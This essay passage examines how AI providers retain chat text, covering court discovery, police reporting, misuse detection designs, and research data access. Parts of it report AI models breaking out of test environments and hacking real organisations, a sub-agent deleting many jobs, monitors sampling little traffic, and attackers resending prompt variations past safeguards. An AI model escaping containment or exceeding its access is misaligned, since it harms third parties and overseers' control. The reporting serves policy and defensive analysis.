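In the United States, police generally need a warrant from a judge to get the contents of someone's chats from a provider. They usually know whose account they want, but federal agents investigating a child-abuse site in 2025 did not. A suspect had told an undercover agent about prompts he had given ChatGPT, and the agents used a warrant to ask OpenAI who had written them. A provider can answer such a request only if it still has the text, or something derived from it, linked to an account.

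OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts to governments and police in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). That is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, although one account can contain years of conversations. The copyright case exposed far more text, but without users' names.

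Police often don't have to ask the provider, because they find the chats on a suspect's phone. TechSpot cites a Washington Post review that found chatbot conversations in 12 public court cases over two years, which is probably an undercount. Opposing parties in civil suits also use them. When a teenager sued several social media companies over addiction and mental health problems, the companies' lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, which included a question about what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. A lawyer at the firm Morgan & Morgan said the messages didn't affect the outcome.

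Legal privilege lets people keep many of their conversations with lawyers, doctors and therapists out of court, but it doesn't generally extend to conversations with chatbots. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the 2025 preservation order by calling for an "AI privilege", saying that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor.

American courts have so far applied existing rules. In *United States v. Heppner*, in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that a man accused of fraud could not withhold documents he had made with Claude while preparing his defence. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that the man's lawyers had not told him to use it, and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' text to the authorities. The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a court in Michigan let a woman representing herself keep her work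 with ChatGPT from her opponents. The court treated the chats as preparation for the case and found that typing them into a program did not amount to showing them to the other side.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because someone without a lawyer has to do the lawyer's preparation herself. But *Heppner* gives users a reason to read a provider's terms, since a broad right to disclose their text may weaken their claim that it was confidential. A new privilege would close this gap, but it would not prevent leaks or necessarily stop a provider's staff from reading the chats.

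### When a provider sees a threat

Providers also report users to the police without a legal demand. OpenAI uses software to look for dangerous conversations, and its staff review some of them. If they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company may contact the police. TechSpot reported that a user in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT about plans to harm his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed the local police. They found that he had also been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation. OpenAI has not said how often it makes such reports.

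In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia whose chats its systems had flagged for violence. Staff considered telling the police but decided not to, because they concluded that the chats did not show a credible, imminent plan. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then contacted the police and, under pressure from Canadian ministers, said it would make its reporting criteria more flexible. Nobody can know whether an earlier report would have prevented the killings.

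Critics could have blamed OpenAI if it had neither kept nor examined the chats, but because its staff had read them, people could ask why they had done nothing about this user. The law sometimes also distinguishes between failing to look and failing to act on what is known. American providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but they don't have to search for it. Altman's comparison with doctors could also count against OpenAI, because confidentiality in those professions has limits. California's highest court held in 1976 that a therapist who concludes that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. It is uncertain whether courts will place a similar duty on AI companies, but a company that reviews chats and records its decisions gives future plaintiffs much more evidence to use.

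This pressure pushes companies to report more people, which can also do harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 users a month write something that alarms a reviewer and ten of them intend to act. If the company reports them all, the police receive the names of 99,990 people who were writing fiction, venting or joking. If it reports only those who name a victim and a date, it will miss some of the ten. People who fear a visit from the police may also stop telling the chatbot about violent thoughts, including some it might have persuaded to get help.

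A company that stored nothing could still use a program to send alerts during conversations. But a reviewer who opened an alert an hour later would have no text to check it against, and would have to either ignore it or report someone based on the alert alone.

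## Detecting misuse across many requests

A company that learns of a new kind of attack can't look for earlier examples if it has already deleted the text that might contain them. The best argument for keeping text that nobody needs today is that it may become relevant later, when nobody can recreate it. Fielding made much the same argument about request lines in 1995.

### Searching old records for a new flaw

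Web operators depend on old logs when someone discovers a serious flaw in widely used software. In July 2025 attackers were exploiting such a flaw in SharePoint, a Microsoft product that many organisations use for internal websites. On 20 July the American cybersecurity agency CISA advised operators to look for POST requests to `/_layouts/15/ToolPane.aspx?DisplayMode=Edit` and for traffic from three network addresses, particularly on 18 and 19 July. Only operators who had stored their logs could check those dates. Microsoft soon reported that the first attempts might go back to 7 July, but operators who kept logs for only a week had already deleted that day's records.

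An operator who had dropped query strings would have lost `DisplayMode=Edit`. That loss was probably bearable, because the log would still have contained the path, time and network address. The attackers' code was in the request body, which a normal log omits anyway. Attacks on the Log4j flaw of 2021 were harder to trace without query strings. If the attacker's expression arrived as a search term, a log of paths alone would show only `GET /search`.

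AI companies have searched old text in the same way. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Two days later Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The review covered more than 141,000 test runs, as PBS reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in three cases a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest case dated from April, at least twelve weeks before the search began, so a 30-day retention limit would have erased its transcript.

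A second search covered far more text. From May 2025 to April 2026, outside contractors who supply human feedback on Claude used it without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological content. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of Anthropic's report, says this affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic used a newer model to check transcripts it had kept. Excluding those written by people testing the safeguards, the model flagged 62, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. If the traffic was steady, a 30-day retention limit would have left only about a twelfth of the exchanges to check.

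In a case from the same risk report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of the agent's sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record.

In all of these cases Anthropic was examining its own tests, contractors and staff, who had less reason than customers to expect privacy from the company. Customers' old transcripts are useful too, but Anthropic's permission to read its internal transcripts doesn't extend to them.

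### How misuse can hide in ordinary requests

Retained text can also help catch misuse as it happens. Suppose the library emails readers a scan of any one chapter of a book but, for copyright reasons, never a whole book. A reader asks for chapter 1 on Monday, chapter 2 on Tuesday, and so on until he has all twelve. The clerk will approve every request if he sees each on its own, but if he keeps a list, he will notice the pattern by the third or fourth.

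If the reader borrows two friends' library cards, the clerk has to compare requests across cards. This is harder to do fairly, because twelve students who each need one chapter of a textbook leave a similar list. If the reader waits ten days between requests and the clerk throws away notes after 30 days, the clerk never sees more than four chapters together. A note of the card, book and chapter is enough, without copies of the scans, as long as the clerk knows in advance what to count.

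Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters a more realistic example in August 2026, according to Axios. Someone might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then ask about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Together the questions are more suspicious than either is alone, but they don't prove misuse, because a consultant could have good reasons to ask both.

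Anthropic's example is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get through. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% for one attempt and about 95% for 300. A program that recorded earlier attempts could suspend the account after ten, but it would need only a count of blocked prompts to do so. Anthropic can also already keep flagged text under zero data retention (ZDR). The example is a good reason to record the attempts that the safeguard recognises, which requires keeping much less than every prompt.

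Stolen API keys are a stronger reason to keep the text of requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that when a thief uses a company's key, each request looks ordinary on its own. The thief can be detected by departures from the customer's usual behaviour. Metadata such as the time, volume and network address of requests may reveal some thefts. If the metadata looks normal, the provider or the customer would have to notice that the work itself had changed, which requires the text.

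### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In February 2026 Anthropic publicly set a goal of writing an internal report on data retention. It wrote in *Previous goals* that offering zero data retention (ZDR) to all customers "would greatly hamper our efforts to detect misuse attempts". It finished the report on 29 March, and on 5 May it announced a major project to change retention for certain future models.

The new rule took effect on 9 June. It applied to Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use, and to Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the same underlying model with more safeguards. Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for these models for 30 days on every platform that offered them. Consumers saw no change, since Anthropic already kept their chats. A business with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn on retention in each workspace where it wanted to use the new models,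 but it could leave its other workspaces unchanged. If a business used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained text stayed in that cloud.

Besides the repeated variations, Anthropic said it hoped to detect state-sponsored espionage and data extortion this way. It restricted and recorded its reviewers' access, and eligible customers could manage the encryption keys and get their own access log. Anthropic promised to delete the text after 30 days, with the usual exceptions for flagged text and text it had to keep by law, but on a separate help page it describes 30 days as a minimum.

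Customers objected quickly. Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026) reports that Microsoft, which resells Claude, told its own employees the day after the launch not to use Fable 5 for work. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Banks, healthcare providers and law firms told Anthropic that they couldn't use the models, and CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* adds that some cited European data protection law.

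Some of the difficulties were administrative. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its customers and change its contracts. Many firms also follow rules about who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports. The firms accepted that a person should review flagged requests, but wanted that person to be their own employee.

Anthropic had predicted in its August risk report, which Axios quotes, that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". But it called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

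### Two designs that leave text with the customer

OpenAI took a different approach. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across a business customer's requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI said its existing checks for zero data retention (ZDR) customers judged each interaction separately. The new system would keep the customer's text on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer held.

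In either case, automated systems would read related interactions and send OpenAI a limited signal. In OpenAI's diagram, the company receives only the alert's category and severity, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI could then act against the account, and a customer who thought OpenAI had made a mistake could choose to share the conversation. The existing ZDR exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material remained.

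The early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. The article also notes that The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic would soften its rule.

Anthropic announced its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* confirms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed the system with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest American banks. A customer can keep the monitored text in its own cloud account, under its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious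 misuse, such as a stolen key or work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and send any flags to the customer. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but a customer that stores the text pays its cloud company to do so.

The two designs have a lot in common, and both differ from the rule of June:

| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
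| Where the text sits | With Anthropic, or in the cloud through which the customer uses Claude | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this | On infrastructure the customer controls; storage at OpenAI is in development |
| Who holds the keys | Eligible customers may manage them | The customer, if it chooses this | The customer |
| What software reads | Text from the past 30 days | A rolling window of unstated length | Related interactions over an unstated period |
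| What signal leaves | A flag that can open the conversation to Anthropic's reviewers | A flag to the customer | Category and severity to OpenAI; full alert to the customer |
| Who reviews the text | A small group at Anthropic | The customer's staff, if it chooses fully automated review by Anthropic | The customer's staff |

EFS has three parts, which customers turn on separately: their own storage, their own keys, and automated review without Anthropic's staff. A company that turned on only its own storage would control where its text was stored, but Anthropic has not said that this alone would stop its staff from reviewing the text.

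It is also unclear from Anthropic's announcement how long EFS customers must keep their text. The DeepLearning.AI comparison says that the 30-day requirement remains, while The Stack reports that customers will store the data under their own retention policies. Both could be true if customers must keep text for at least 30 days but may keep it longer.

Sending flags to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose key has been stolen, for example, knows better than Anthropic what work its employees were doing. But if the customer is the one misusing the model, only the culprit would be warned. OpenAI's design addresses this by sending OpenAI a signal it can act on. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether it receives one too.

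Attackers who spread their work over several customers are a problem for both designs. If someone steals keys from three companies and splits a task among them, each company's store will contain a third of it. To see the whole task, a program would have to read all three stores or collect something derived from each, such as a list of suspicious topics. Anthropic says detection requires comparing data across accounts, which is easier to reconcile with separate, customer-held stores if one customer owns all the accounts. OpenAI also wants to catch people who coordinate across accounts, but hasn't explained how it would do so across customers.

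### How far the two systems have got

OpenAI planned to start rolling out its system and publish a technical white paper in September. As of early December, the paper doesn't appear to be public, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced a wider release. Outsiders therefore can't check OpenAI's central claim that the system can follow patterns over time without letting anyone at the company read the text.

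Anthropic's progress is hard to judge because its pages are inconsistent. The request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes EFS as already "rolling out to eligible customers in phases". But Anthropic still says on a help page it updated after releasing Fable 5.2 in November that EFS "will roll out in phases". Perhaps a few customers have it, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced that it is broadly available.

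In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ZDR, mostly for their own internal applications. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement. For these customers, Anthropic is doing without the retained window it called essential in August. Large, vetted companies may well be less likely to misuse a model, but they are attractive targets for key theft, and stolen keys were one of Anthropic's main reasons for the rule.

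### Whether this is still zero retention

CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, cites Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, as saying that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without remembering something from earlier. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI originally disagreed about who should keep the evidence. In his account, Anthropic wanted to keep enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the evidence and the provider to keep only the alert.

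OpenAI's definition of zero data retention (ZDR) makes its claim easier to defend, because it covers only what OpenAI keeps. If a hospital stores its prompts on its own servers, they can stay there for as long as monitoring requires without OpenAI breaking its promise. The term is a poor fit for encrypted text on OpenAI's own machines, since OpenAI is still storing the text. OpenAI may agree, because at one point in its post it uses the phrase "ZDR deployments" only for infrastructure that customers control.

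Anthropic makes a broader claim in a passage quoted by CX Today, that EFS gives customers "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". For a customer that chooses all three options, this may be nearly true of privacy from Anthropic's employees, but it isn't true of privacy from everyone else. Under ordinary ZDR, most text is gone from the provider's systems after the answer, and the customer doesn't have to keep a copy. Under EFS, the customer has to maintain a store that an intruder could copy or an opposing party could demand. The DeepLearning.AI comparison adds that neither company has said whether someone suing the AI provider could get access to that store.

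A company's software may still be able to read text that its employees can't. A program has to decrypt text before it can check it for a cyberattack, unless it uses special methods that neither company has described. Sholto Douglas, of Anthropic's technical staff, said the monitoring is "done via automated systems we provide to you", which leaves open where the decrypted text goes while the program runs.

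One possible answer is confidential computing, in which a processor runs a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't inspect. With remote attestation, the processor issues a signed statement of which program it is running, so a customer can check the program before releasing a key. OpenAI's Sai Deep Tetali discusses both techniques in a conference talk, and Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. For example, if a customer approves a program that reports only a category and severity, and OpenAI later updates it to report a short summary, somebody has to notice the change and decide whether to approve the new version.

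The stored record could in principle be much smaller than the text. A program could keep one number for each account, raise it after a suspicious request, lower it over time and delete each prompt at once. But then nobody could check old prompts for a newly discovered kind of misuse, and a customer who had lost access would struggle to show that the number was wrong. Both companies chose to have the text kept somewhere, which helps with these problems but means that "zero" describes only what the provider itself stores.

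### What threat reports reveal

There is little published evidence that retained text catches misuse that a check on each request would miss. The most direct statement is in Anthropic's August risk report. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had seen attackers use a compromised account or API key against the customer's own systems, data or employees, and had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is consistent with the argument for retention, but the account doesn't give a number more exact than "several" or the time between the first request and detection. It also doesn't say whether Anthropic needed the text or could have used metadata.

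Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes individual attacks in more detail. In one, criminals stole AI keys from a company's software vendors and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A 30-day window could contain the whole episode, whereas a seven-day window would never contain more than about a third of it. The longer window would help in working out everything the thieves had done, though it might not be needed to catch them, because their activity in the first week could have been suspicious enough.

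Other attacks in the report were over much sooner. In one, the attacker used a single stolen developer token to gain full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A month of stored text may help investigators after such an attack, but only a program that reads requests almost immediately could help stop it.

The report also covers distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic claims that operators affiliated with Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day at their peak from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is around 850 per account per day, and many of those requests might have looked harmless on their own. This is a good reason to compare accounts but a weaker reason to keep text for a month, since traffic on this scale would probably stand out within days, and payment details or request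 timing might link the accounts without any text.

Only one misuse case in the threat report, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic found the others on older models, which the June rule doesn't cover, so the report can't show what that rule added. Perhaps the additional safeguards on the new models kept attackers away, or perhaps attackers preferred models they already knew. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

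A threat report also includes only the attacks that somebody noticed. If an attacker used a ZDR customer's account and no single request raised an alarm, there would be no stored text to examine and probably no case to report, so the absence of such cases doesn't show that ZDR is safe. Anthropic describes the cases it does report as notable and novel examples, not typical ones, so they can't be used to estimate how often similar attacks occur.

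A provider can keep text without examining it. According to the blog ai.rud.is, one monitor of Anthropic's internal use of Claude covers all of some kinds of traffic but only 5% of another. A second monitor, which has access to prompts as well as outputs, samples as little as 0.2% of certain requests that use tools. The incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all occurred in traffic sampled at that 0.2% rate, according to the blog. For customers' traffic, Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a goal of automating attack investigations across many users by 1 January 2027, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. EFS, which offers review without Anthropic's staff, will need automated systems that do much of this work well.

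Anthropic has published no explanation of why the window is 30 days rather than 10 or 60. Help Net Security notes that the company argues only for "a meaningful period of time". A longer window can reveal slower attacks, but each extra day adds text that someone with access could abuse. The Next Web mentions that the surveillance company Flock Safety cut its retention to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of abuse by police.

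Anthropic could measure part of the benefit of keeping text longer by using text it already has. It could take the attacks it detected within the 30-day window, hide everything more than seven days old from the detection software, and count how many attacks the software would still have caught and how much later. Suppose the software caught 40 attacks with 30 days of text, 38 with 14 days and 25 with seven. That would be a strong reason to keep text for two weeks but a rather weak one to keep it for a month, unless the last two attacks were exceptionally serious. Anthropic would also have to count the innocent customers flagged at each length, since comparing more requests creates more chances for coincidental matches. The test would not cover attacks that take longer than a month, and attackers who learned the length of the window could adapt to it.

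## Access for researchers, competitors and users themselves

A company that stores what people type can usually learn more from it than outsiders can. Researchers and competitors would like some of that knowledge, and users may want to see what the company holds about them. In 2006 AOL, then a large American internet provider with its own search service, published its customers' searches to help researchers.

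### The AOL release of August 2006

On 4 August AOL's research division posted a file of about 20 million searches, made by more than 650,000 customers over three months, on a public website. AOL intended it for academics, who rarely see real searches on that scale, but anyone could download it and nobody had asked the customers. AOL took the file down by 7 August, but other people had already copied it, and copies are still online. Swartz reports in *AOL exposes search records* that AOL apologised and called the release unauthorised.

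Each line contained the text of a search, the time, and the site the customer clicked on, if any. AOL had replaced each customer's name with a number, which was the same for all of that customer's searches. Researchers need an identifier like this to study how people reword a search that fails, but it also let a reader go through three months of one person's searches in order.

Within days, reporters at The New York Times had identified customer 4417749. Battelle Media's *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher* (2006) reproduces the main passage of their article. The customer had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for several people with the surname Arnold, and for homes sold in a named housing development nearby. These searches led the reporters to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. "Those are my searches," she said, when one of them read part of the list to her.

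A hypothetical example shows why a few searches were enough. Suppose a town has 20,000 residents, of whom 40 share a surname and 200 live in one development. A search for landscapers in the town could have come from any of the 20,000. If surname and address are unrelated, the expected number of people in both smaller groups is 40 × 200 / 20,000, or 0.4. A reporter who finds one household in both has therefore probably found the right one. No single search would have identified that household, and the reporter could combine the searches only because they carried the same user number.

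People also search for names and places that have nothing to do with them, so the reporter still has to check. Arnold often looked up her friends' illnesses, so someone who identified her correctly could still have drawn the wrong conclusions about her health. Similarly, someone who read the library visitor's searches might think she was the one who couldn't sleep.

AOL said that "there was no personally identifiable data linked to these accounts", but conceded that searches can contain such information. EFF replied that this information made it all too easy to link the records to a person. AOL's statement was accurate about the account details it had removed, but Arnold's searches identified her without them.

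AOL's chief technology officer, Maureen Govern, left later that month after less than a year in the job. AOL also dismissed the researcher who had posted the file and that researcher's supervisor. Customers sued, and in 2013 AOL agreed to settle for up to $5 million. KDnuggets (2006) called it ironic that Google had fought a government subpoena for its search records only months earlier. The judge in that case refused to release 5,000 queries, which would have revealed much less than AOL's file because they would not have included user numbers.

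Geist (2006) argued in *Why the AOL Search Fiasco Matters* that search companies should not keep search data for any significant period. A retention limit would reduce the damage from a release only if it were short. AOL's file covered only three months, so a company that deleted every search after 90 days could still have released a file of about the same size.

Search companies became much more cautious about sharing logs. When Microsoft researchers released ORCAS, a large set of Bing searches, in 2020, they left out user ID numbers and included only queries that several people had made. Such a file is far safer than AOL's, but researchers can't use it to study rare searches or how one person's search develops.

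### Searches that Google has to share

Competition law has since restored access to fuller search data. A search engine improves by recording what people search for and which results they choose, so the largest one can improve fastest. Brookings' *Privacy protections in the Google search case* calls data access the remedy most likely to produce a rival that can match Google.

In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. On 2 September 2025 he ordered Google to give qualified competitors data from its search index and data on how users interact with results, but not its advertising data. According to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*, the remedy lasts six years and Google appealed in January 2026. Before sharing the user data, Google must apply privacy safeguards, and a technical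 committee will advise on them. AI companies can qualify because recipients may plan to compete either in the general search market or against it, but they must also meet security standards and pose no risk to national security. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Comparing the EU DMA to the Search-Query Data-Sharing Remedy* describes the American remedy as narrower than its European counterpart, with a cap on what Google must share.

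The European counterpart is Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. It requires Google to offer other search engines data on queries, rankings, clicks and views, and to anonymise any personal data in it. The dataset Google began offering in March 2024 included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. According to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*, this threshold removed 90 to 100 per cent of unique queries, and only one company took a licence.

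On 16 July 2026 the European Commission replaced Google's method with its own. The main difference is that the Commission's threshold applies to each part of a query rather than to the whole query. Suppose someone in Ireland types "insomnia after divorce drogheda". Few others will have typed those four words in that order, so Google's rule would have removed the query. Under the new rule, software splits the query into words and picks out any full names, addresses or phone numbers. The query is kept if more than 50 signed-in users in Europe have searched for each of these parts, even if only one person has combined them. The Commission estimates that this removes 10 to 20 per cent of unique queries.

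Google must then remove any query longer than 95 per cent of those in its language, because long queries are more likely to be private text pasted in by mistake. For English, the limit is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters. Google must also reduce the user's location to a large region and the device to a broad type. If fewer than 1,000 signed-in users searched that day with the same region, device type and language, Google replaces the region with the country. If there are still too few, it removes the record.

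Most importantly, Google removes the account name, network address and exact time from every record, so a recipient can't link one user's searches together. The one exception is a chain of up to three searches in which the user rewords the first, for example by adding a word. The Commission's decision cites the AOL release as the danger to avoid. Without a number linking them, the searches for landscapers, for people named Arnold and for homes in the development would reach a recipient as separate records among many others.

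Contracts are supposed to deal with the remaining risk. Desfontaines explains in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* that a recipient must keep the data apart from its other systems, not try to identify anyone, and delete the data after 13 months. An independent auditor checks the arrangements before the first delivery and every year afterwards. As a paid adviser, Desfontaines helped the Commission design the method.

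Google claims that the method is unsafe. Its scientists told the Commission that they had needed less than two hours to identify individual users from data treated under the April draft. The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* considers that figure plausible. The Commission answered that Google had looked for worst cases, with 10 to 15 engineers and none of the controls that a recipient would face. After the consultation, the Commission enlarged the regions and raised the minimum group size from 50 to 1,000 users.

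The Commission's own experts tried to work out which queries came from the same person. For queries on a similar topic in a group of 1,000, they succeeded as little as 10 per cent of the time, and for unrelated queries they barely beat chance. In another test, a language model proposed 30,000 possible sets of queries by one user. The experts read the five most sensitive sets and found that none directly identified anyone, but five sets are too few to give much confidence in the result.

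These results are largely compatible. Google showed that a determined expert can identify a few people, and the Commission showed that identifying a chosen person, or thousands of people, is hard. The Commission's standard allows for a few identifications. Whether that is acceptable depends on how well the contracts work, and nobody has yet tried them. Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon criticised the April draft independently of both sides in *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*.

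Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, pointed out that the order anonymises only the person who typed the query. If the library visitor searches for her sister by name, and enough other people have searched for someone of that name, the name goes to Google's competitors. European data protection law still covers the sister, but she is unlikely to know she has grounds for complaint. Talus also warned that the anonymisation method may not be good enough in other cases, where no regulator has prescribed the contracts and audits.

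### Chatbots as recipients

Google argued that AI chatbots are virtual assistants, not search engines, so their providers can't ask for the data. The Commission disagreed because a chatbot that searches the web has a component that finds and ranks pages much as any search engine does, and the legal definition doesn't require the answer to take a particular form. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT easily exceeds that threshold. A recipient must also either have offered search in the EU for two years or be a newer company with more than €50 million of investment.

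A chatbot company may use the data to improve how its product finds web pages, but not to train the general-purpose model behind it. It must also test any model it trains on the data to make sure the model doesn't repeat the searches.

Google has to finish its pricing offer by January 2027, after which the first deliveries could begin. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google appealed to an EU court at the end of September 2026 and asked for the order to be suspended during the appeal. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on that request. According to Rijo's *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (2026), the search company DuckDuckGo objects that recipients must pass audits, while Google's reports on its own costs and the effects of its filters go unchecked.

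Google's Kent Walker objected that companies would receive Europeans' searches "without user knowledge or consent", according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). AOL's customers could have raised the same objection, but AOL made whole search histories permanently public, while the Commission's order gives separate searches to a few audited companies for 13 months.

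So far the order covers little of people's conversations with AI. Google must share only the first query of each session in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, and the Commission has left Gemini for later talks. The order may therefore give OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, access to Google searches without giving Google's competitors a similar right to what people type into ChatGPT.

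### How researchers study conversations with AI

Some researchers have collected conversations themselves. For WildChat, Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to OpenAI's models through a public website in 2023 and 2024, in return for users' permission to collect and publish their chats. The first version contained a million conversations from about 200,000 network addresses. The researchers used software to remove names and similar details, and replaced each network address with a hash.

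WildChat is especially useful because anyone can read the conversations and check what others say about them. But its users agreed to have their chats published in exchange for free access, and they may be quite unlike people who pay for a subscription or ask about their health. The removal of names was also incomplete. *Trust No Bot* (2024), by Mireshghallah and colleagues, found identifying details in 48% of the WildChat conversations about translation, perhaps because people paste in whole letters and documents. The hash has the same weakness as AOL's numbers, since conversations from one address carry the same hash and a reader can link them. A user who agrees to publish her own words can also hardly consent on behalf of other people whose words she includes, such as her sister's doctor.

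Language models have made it easier to identify people from such text than it was in 2006, when the reporters had to find Arnold by hand. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, with the participants' consent and without their names. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 interviews in which scientists described their research. Using ordinary models with web search, Li linked six of them to particular publications.

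Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024, is meant to let researchers learn about conversations without reading them. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, so the visitor's chat might become "advice on a relative's sleep problems". Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Clio discards groups with too few users, and a model checks the rest for private information before any person sees them. The researchers applied Clio to a million conversations with Claude. In a separate test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

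Clio leaves out rare uses for much the same reason that Google's 30-user rule left out rare searches. A rare use may, however, be the one a safety researcher most wants to find. Anthropic has also used Clio to look for abuse, and authorised staff can trace a group of conversations back to accounts for that purpose. Outsiders can't compare the summaries with the conversations, so they have to trust that the model summarised the conversations correctly.

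The privacy protection isn't complete either. *Cliopatra* (2026) describes an attack in which someone adds chats written so that the system groups a target's chat with them and includes its details in the group's description. In tests on artificial medical chats, an attacker who knew the target's basic demographics and one symptom recovered the target's medical history 39% of the time. *Urania* (2025), by researchers mostly at Google, proposes a similar system with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published result. A stricter limit leaves less detail in that result.

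Providers also publish studies of their own users. OpenAI's largest, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. Models sorted the messages into categories, and no researcher read them. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from about half to more than 70% in a year. Microsoft studied 37.5 million Copilot conversations from 2025 in a similar way. In January 2026, Anthropic reported on a million conversations with its consumer apps and a million exchanges through its API.

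These company samples probably represent ordinary users much better than WildChat does, though some are about the same size. But each company chooses what to ask and publish. OpenAI left out people who had opted out of training and chats that users had deleted, which was right but probably removed some of the most sensitive uses. OpenAI used WildChat to check whether its models classified messages as a person would, because people could read those conversations. This public test would not have been possible if the field had only provider studies.

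The Digital Services Act may soon open another route. It lets approved researchers demand data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, and this rule will apply to ChatGPT about four months after its designation in August 2026. It is unclear whether researchers will be able to get prompts this way, or only figures about them.

### What users can get

The easiest record for users to see is their own chat history, which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let them download. Participants in the *Promptile* study obtained their conversations this way. An export usually contains what the user could already see in the app. It is unlikely to include deleted chats that the provider still holds, temporary chats in a safety log, or the scores that a classifier gave the user's messages.

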